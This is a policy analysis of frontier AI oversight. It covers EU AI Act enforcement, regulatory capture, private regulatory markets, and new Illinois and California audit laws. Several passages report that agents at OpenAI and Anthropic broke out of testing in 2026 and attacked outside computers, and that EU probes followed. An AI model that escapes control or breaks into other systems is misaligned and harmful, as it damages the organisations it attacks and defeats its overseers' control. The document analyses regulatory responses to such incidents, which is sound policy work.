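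The study is a limited guide to AI. Plants chose whether to come forward, so those that did may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. AI testers also still disagree about how to measure whether a safeguard works, whereas inspectors know how to measure chimney emissions.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

That uncertainty makes it hard to decide what the law should penalise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a legal requirement. A principle might state that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clearer, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies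 less sure what they must do.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, although they would write some requirements as rules from the start. Regulators and outside organisations should watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently hire people who can do this. As knowledge improves, the law should probably become more specific. The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

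- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

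Anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start. Regulators' limited expertise is also a problem for the cooperative approach, because officials who don't know enough to write a good testing rule may also struggle to judge a company's own test. A developer with good lawyers can argue that its practices meet almost any principle, so fines may be rare until the rules become more precise. The last assumption fits the largest developers much better than a start-up that cannot afford a legal department.

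*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that central, one-size-fits-all regulation suits AI badly. Reporting rules, for example, tend to assume a large company that keeps control of its model, so they fit poorly when someone in a dorm room publishes a model that anyone can copy and change. The chapter proposes co-governance, in which ordinary people get some of the decision-making authority and some influence over the agenda, for instance through citizens' assemblies.

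In a related proposal, Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to take the firm to court if the regulator will not. This is a useful protection when the regulator and the firm have grown too friendly. Citizens' assemblies are harder to fit into AI regulation. They could help decide which risks the public will accept, but they could hardly judge a failed safeguard two weeks before a release. Many existing examples of co-governance also concern local matters, and the chapter concedes that AI is perhaps the opposite of a local issue.

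### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to building the pyramid for frontier AI, with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code through consultations, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). About 1,000 participants took part, including AI companies, researchers and campaign groups.

The drafting was contentious. In March 2025, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, insisted that developers must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy as well as to health and safety. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

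Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta is the most prominent developer that did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the underlying law, has promised to place more trust in signers. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in more detail. Signing does not exempt a company from the law. Refusing to sign is not an offence, but a company that refuses must still meet the same legal duties in some other way, so the Code is voluntary only in a limited sense.

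The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel it. Christoph describes the Office's main powers as a sequence of increasingly tough measures, much like the one Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Used on OpenAI and Anthropic by early December 2026? |
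|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Talk to developers informally and point them to the Code | Yes |
| Information request | Require documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | No |
| Required measures | Demand changes, or make a company's own promises legally binding | No |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | No |
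| Removal | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No |

The Commission's power to make promises binding is especially relevant to the Accord's weakness. A developer under pressure can offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can accept the offer, make it binding, and close the case. If the developer breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case. The developer still chooses the remedy, which should suit it better than an order, but it can no longer quietly drop the promise when a launch approaches.

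The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how evaluations and fines work. Officials can ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can also make the developer switch off logging so it cannot see what they test. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

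In an emergency, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears to have broken the Act. In the hypothetical case of the model that attacks hospital software, the Commission could use this power to stop the release on day 15.

### The first requests for information

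Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act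 Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Responsive regulation should work this way, sparing companies some formal demands when they are already talking to the regulator.

Although the documents were titled "Simple request for information", Mondaq treats them as legally binding. This is in line with the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which covers general-purpose models and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Under some other parts of the Act, companies may ignore a simple request.

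The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were a harder case for the Commission. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that the two companies briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before it could compel them to. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

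The Commission received the replies to its requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

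This partly supports the case for penalties. Persuasion produced an early warning but not enough detail, and the regulator could then compel answers. But the Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether compulsion produced better information. The warning also came before the Commission could fine anyone. A company that discovers a similar incident now has more reason to consult its lawyers before reporting it, although the Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

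The companies may also have a good legal defence. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, legislators wrote the Act for finished models and failed to cover accidents that happen earlier, as supporters of voluntary partnership predicted.

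Even if the Commission wins that argument, it may hesitate to go much higher up the pyramid. Christoph compares its position with its enforcement of the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened several cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year, even though the team enforcing it was larger and more experienced. The Commission must also consider the United States, where President Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies.

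### OpenAI's proposal for federal rules

Some developers now want legal obligations at home too. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called on Congress to pass a national safety law that builds on recent state laws. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Those that failed to do so would face "enforceable consequences", but the proposal does not specify how large the penalties should be.

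OpenAI would also make CAISI a permanent institution with more money and staff. Once it had enough of both, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would have a legal deadline, and if it ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. On its present budget, CAISI could miss many deadlines, and developers could then release those models untested.

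Companies that ask for regulation usually stand to gain from it. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws on the same risks, so the company would not have to follow several sets of rules. Still, OpenAI's support for regulation weakens the claim that developers will cooperate only if they are unregulated. The proposal would also prevent a rival from gaining an advantage simply by refusing to be tested.

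The proposal leaves out the strongest sanctions, those at the top of the pyramid. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If its testers found on day 6 that a model's safeguards failed, the company's chief executive could still release it on day 15, as long as the company published the findings and explained how it had responded.

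## The case for keeping regulators at a distance from developers

Some critics think a public body is in a weak position if it needs a developer's permission to examine a model. Suppose a testing body finds that a safeguard fails and wants to publish the result. Because access is voluntary, the developer can give the testers an older version of the model next time, or fewer days, or no access at all. The head of the testing body knows this could leave her staff with nothing to test, so she has a reason to soften the finding even if nobody threatens her. The critics conclude that the law should set developers' duties, and that an agency that doesn't need the companies' goodwill should enforce them.

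Ayres and Braithwaite also want legal penalties, but they would have regulators treat cooperative firms more gently than hostile ones. An arm's-length regulator would inspect both the same way.

In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, took this position in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that British regulators cannot stop the release of a dangerous system. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Lord Holmes had already written in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach "can no longer be accepted".

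US Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers should be allowed to advise on safety standards but not write them.

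### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has a lot at stake while the public's losses are spread across many people.

For example, suppose a rule requiring a month of outside testing would cost five developers $200 million each and spare 300 million people harm worth an average of $10 each. The rule would prevent $3 billion in harm at a cost of $1 billion. But each developer could sensibly spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $10, so officials would hear mostly from the developers.

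In Stigler's model, established companies typically use regulation to keep new competitors out. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies get rules weakened or blocked.

Regulatory capture is easy to allege, so the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause it, since a rule can suit an industry without being the result of capture.

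If a developer complains and a testing body then drops a test of whether AI models help with biological weapons, this is capture only if the test was useful and the complaint caused the change. The testers might already have been planning to replace a bad test. An outsider would need emails and meeting notes to find out, and confidentiality agreements usually cover these, so a lack of proven cases among testing bodies is only weakly reassuring.

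Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces regulation's benefits. A weakly captured testing body could still be worth keeping.

### Three channels of influence

The first way a developer can influence testing is by controlling information. It can choose which version of a model the testers see, what tools they get and how long they have. It can also send so many documents that the testers don't have time to find the important ones. If the testers rely on the developer's own results, they may never learn about an experiment that went badly.

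*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in public comments to US agencies. It analysed the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. That is reassuring about public comments, but anyone can file or read those, whereas a developer whose model is being tested holds most of the evidence and shares it with the testing body in private.

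The movement of staff between government and industry, often called the revolving door, is a second channel. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. A senior tester at a testing body might go easy on a developer she hopes to join. If she came from that developer, she might trust its methods because she helped design them. A government could make testers wait before taking industry jobs and forbid them to own shares in companies they test. But it could hardly refuse to hire from developers, because they employ many of the people who know how to do the work.

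People can also come to share an industry's outlook without being offered anything. Testers and developers may have studied together, and may attend the same conferences and admire the same researchers. If they all assume that a model will be released and consider only how to make it safer, nobody asks whether it should be released. This is probably the hardest form of influence to detect, because everyone involved is sincere. It also fits Carpenter and Moss's standard poorly, since the company may not have intended it. Shared beliefs can be correct, so agreement between testers and developers is not in itself evidence of capture.

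### What researchers have found in AI policy

The best-known study of how AI companies influence US policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, dates from early 2024, before most of today's arrangements existed. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

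| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
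| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The revolving door was not among the most common answers. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, rather than the heavy rules against newcomers that Stigler described. Most also thought industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had.

The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The researchers also found some of the experts through their own contacts. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to apply any test of capture that depends on knowing the public interest.

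Two years later, Birhane and colleagues took a more systematic approach, listing 27 mechanisms of capture and finding 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, or breaking laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. Companies and officials most often justified their conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

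Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is much broader than Carpenter and Moss's. A company that violates copyright law may behave badly without capturing a regulator. News articles are also a skewed sample, because they rarely cover quiet meetings where an official says no.

### Whether voluntary schemes displace laws

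Even an honest testing body could do harm by making legislation seem less urgent. After a frightening incident, voters want the government to act. If companies sign an agreement within weeks, it may satisfy enough voters that legislators turn to other issues, and the companies can then ask for time to let the agreement work.

Events in the UK fit this argument. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. The minister described the Institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry complained that consultation on a promised AI bill had slipped again. The government had made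 no commitments by 14 November 2026, its deadline for answering the committee's report, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

This does not show that the Institute caused the delay. Ministers may not want a broad AI law, and the reason they gave in 2025 was that existing regulators could deal with most AI. American experience also counts against a strong version of the argument. While voluntary testing was under way, three US states passed laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published proposals for federal legislation, as ARI notes.

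The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Democratic committee leaders in the House, who will be able to issue subpoenas from January, have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

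Passing a law will be much harder. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours who supports stricter rules, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to vote with all the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to do the same.

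Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and about when developers should pay for harm their models cause. AP reports that lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. It is also unclear how much voters care about dangerous models. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two, and some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills.

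The most likely results are therefore hearings and narrower measures, perhaps attached to a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. According to National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after 2028 unless there is a major AI incident.

The White House Accord has not stopped legislators from proposing laws, but it could help the president resist them. The companies' first deadlines fall before and after the new Congress opens. If the companies meet them, the president can point to progress as lawmakers begin work on their bills.

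### What a distant regulator could know

The main objection to keeping regulators at a distance follows from Leung's point that officials who don't draw on what developers know may forbid the wrong thing. British regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation between regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) add that a single regulator might not understand how hospitals, law firms and other users differ.

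The critics reply that a regulator need not depend on goodwill for information if the law requires companies to provide it. The Joint Committee would require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. High-risk systems would need advance approval from a new oversight body, which could also order unsafe ones off the market. The committee would also ban the development of AI so powerful that it might escape human control.

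ARI's plan contains more detail about how officials would stay informed:

- **Compulsory disclosure.** Developers would report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days.
- **Inspection.** Government examiners would test models and check whether each developer follows its published safety framework. A permanent team would oversee each company, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.
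- **Emergency orders.** Senior officials could halt a model's development or release at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

In the hypothetical case of the model that attacks hospital software, officials could issue an order on day 14 and hold the release until day 17 while they went to court. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Government testers who had reproduced the attacks could provide it, but an agency that had only read the developer's filings might struggle to.

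The inspection team would also work with the same company all year, which is how a shared outlook develops. ARI accepts this much contact because the examiners' access would not depend on the company's consent. Legal duties could protect developers too. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, companies are giving in to informal pressure under unpublished rules.

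Some critics would go as far as licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, supports an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Under a similar system for AI, the developer would have to show that its model was safe, so officials would not need to discover every danger themselves, though they would still have to know enough to judge the developer's evidence.

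Stigler's theory is also awkward for these critics on the question of licensing, because he was writing about agencies with legal powers, including the power to decide who may enter a trade. Lobbyists have more to gain from influencing a body that can forbid a release than one that can only give advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to control AI may expose the public to capture, since they will seek expertise from the dominant companies. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that other groups could also capture a central regulator. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might use it to block AI systems that threaten their incomes.

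ARI's plan reduces one of these risks by covering only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model above a very high computing threshold. A start-up would therefore not need a large legal department to enter the market. The plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress could then let the system lapse if it had come to serve the companies, although the companies could just as easily lobby for that if the system was working.

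## The case for independent bodies between developers and government

Other reformers think officials and developers make poor checks on each other. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill may go easy on it, and those who keep their distance may not understand what they are regulating. These reformers would give the checking to a separate organisation with the skills of a technology company but no frontier models of its own to sell. The government would supervise that organisation instead of testing every model itself.

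### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published the best-known plan in 2019. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies, so Clark has a stake in the design.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that when governments know too little to write detailed rules for AI, they tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, so people who do not answer to voters decide how much risk the public should bear. This mattered little when a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree much more about what makes an AI hiring system fair.

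Their solution is for the government to decide what regulation must achieve and for private companies to work out how. They use the example of biological weapons, which would go roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcome: a frontier model must not make it significantly easier for terrorists to produce a biological weapon.
2. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed private regulator.
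3. Testing companies apply for licences. An expert group judges whether their methods justify high confidence that a model meets the outcome. The group relies on its own judgement at first and may add specific measurements later.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed regulator and pays its fees. The regulator tests the developer's models and tells it what to fix. With the government's authorisation, it can also collect fines.
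5. The government keeps checking whether each private regulator achieves the outcome. If one fails, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a developer faces penalties if it does not hire a licensed regulator or loses good standing with the one it hires.

The private regulators compete for customers by being cheaper and more efficient, but they are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investors and engineers to invent better tests, which they think government agencies are badly placed to do. A private regulator could also work in several countries if each chose to license it. The United States and China could then use some of the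 same testers without agreeing on a common standard.

The nearest existing example is probably FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers. It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and oversees FINRA's work. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some critics think it has come to resemble a government body. It therefore offers little evidence about whether competition between private regulators would work.

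Frontier AI may also have too few developers for this kind of market. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. If three private regulators shared the White House Accord's six signers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its business. The plan would also save officials little work. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are far fewer frontier developers than that. The idea seems better suited to the many companies that use AI in banking or hiring.

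### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws heavily on regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies. Each would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

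In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, where people defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. He thinks no AI developer could afford to pay for all the harm people do with its models. He also fears that without such protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards case by case.

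The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an internal system escapes and attacks someone else's computers. So the victims of the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 could probably still have sued.

Other victims would lose out. Suppose a certified developer releases the model that can attack hospital software, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal, who may have no money, but usually not the developer. The hospital would have a better case against the developer if the company had released the model after its own testers showed that the safeguards failed, since a court might call that gross negligence. As a compromise, Ball suggests that the protection could stop at a certain amount of damage,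 such as $500 million, or that courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that the body had certified would lose its protection against lawsuits. This rule is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, because a disaster at one client could expose all the others. But the commission might be reluctant to revoke a licence if doing so would expose three large developers to lawsuits because of a bad audit at one of them.

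| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Who pays the private regulator? | The developer that chooses it | The proposal does not specify |
| Can victims of a user's misuse sue the developer? | The proposal offers developers no special protection | Usually not, if the developer is certified |
| Who can withdraw the private regulator's licence? | The government | A government commission |
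| What happens to its clients then? | They must find another licensed regulator or face penalties | They lose their protection from lawsuits |

### An auditor that its client can dismiss

Both plans let developers choose who audits them. This gives auditors a reason to overlook serious faults, because reporting one may lose them the client.

The threat of losing its licence should discourage an auditor from hiding faults to keep clients, but how well this works depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of three developers and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, that client leaves and the auditor loses $2 million a year. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $6 million. Staying silent is more profitable unless the chance of discovery is more than one in three.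 An auditor with ten clients would be risking $20 million to keep $2 million, so a chance of just over one in ten would be enough to make reporting the better choice. These figures are invented, and some clients would stay after a bad report, but the example suggests that the threat is weakest where auditors have few clients to lose, as in frontier AI.

Hadfield replies that public regulators face temptations too, including the hope of a job in industry and pressure from politicians who depend on campaign donations. A private regulator's income lets it hire experts without waiting for politicians to approve a budget. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may be less likely.

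The case for private regulators depends on the government supervising them, and Hadfield and Clark describe two cases in which it delegated checks to private companies without supervising them enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from lawsuits over their mistakes. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had far too little money to check the company's work.

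Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. A public body could assign auditors at random, so that a developer could not reward a friendly one with next year's contract. Developers could also pay into a common fund that gives each auditor a fixed fee. In the example above, the auditor would then lose nothing by reporting the fault, and even a small chance of losing its licence would be a reason to report it.

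Economists tested this approach on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

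This is encouraging, but the experiment combined several changes, so the effect of random assignment alone is hard to isolate. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than settling whether a safeguard is good enough. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and developers would worry about revealing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they had not picked.

Random assignment also conflicts with regulatory markets. If developers cannot choose or switch private regulators, those regulators have less reason to invent cheaper and better tests. It might work better to let each developer choose its main regulator and have a randomly assigned auditor repeat some of the tests.

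### Who counts as independent under the Accord

The White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors, does not address this problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep their promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. It might also exclude a major risk from the audit, which could lead customers to mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

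Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her firm would probably gain from stricter rules about who may audit. Her criticism still holds up, since anyone can check it against the Accord's text. Her business interest matters more in judging her remedies. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest, and independent review of their work. These would all be useful, but developers could still choose and pay their own auditors, which is how assessment firms get their business.

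### The first audit laws

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required developers to disclose how they manage risk, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither state's law requires annual outside audits. The Illinois law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028.

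Carahsoft, a technology vendor, summarizes the main terms. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary of each audit and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and must also be sent to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can impose them. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in a little over an hour, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

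The audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would set the required outcome instead. An annual audit is also too infrequent to catch a sudden problem promptly. In the hypothetical hospital case, the auditor might arrive months after the release on day 15.

California has instead focused on who the auditors are. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can gain and lose the status of "independent verification organization". Developers do not have to hire one of these organizations, but the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows those that do to pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

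SB 813 is linked to Ball's proposal through Fathom. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. An early version of the bill might have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). The final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. California kept the voluntary part of Ball's plan but removed most of the reward for joining. Developers may still want a verifier's report to show to customers or a jury, but that is a much weaker incentive than legal protection.

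AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits that check compliance with California's AI laws. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for them:

- An auditor may not review a system or control that it helped to design or run.
- It may not assign someone to an audit who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months.
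- Its report must state what it did not assess and any important gaps in its access.
- It may not punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The rules on changing jobs are weaker than in earlier drafts, which banned auditors from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. Under the final law, people may not discuss a job with the developer while they work on the audit, but they can start as soon as their part is over.

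MLex (2026) describes the two California laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. For now, California regulates auditors that its main AI safety law does not require developers to hire, while Illinois requires audits. The Accord's signers agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before its register opens. The first auditors will therefore have to settle many questions of method and independence with the companies paying them.

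### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside evaluator working inside a developer could learn about a problem much sooner than an auditor who checks once a year. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would admit them too.

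In the hospital case, an embedded evaluator might hear about the attacks on day 1 and watch the developer try to fix the safeguards. She could also see experiments that never appear in an annual report. But both pledges are voluntary, and she would face the same pressures as any other auditor if the company chose her, paid her and could remove her. If her contract also let her report only to the developer, officials might still know nothing about the model on day 15.

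## Whether regulators get the information they need

Officials can also learn about a model by testing it themselves. How much they learn this way depends on what the developer gives them to test and what it tells them about the model's history.

### What each side gets from the testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement by the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally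 binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

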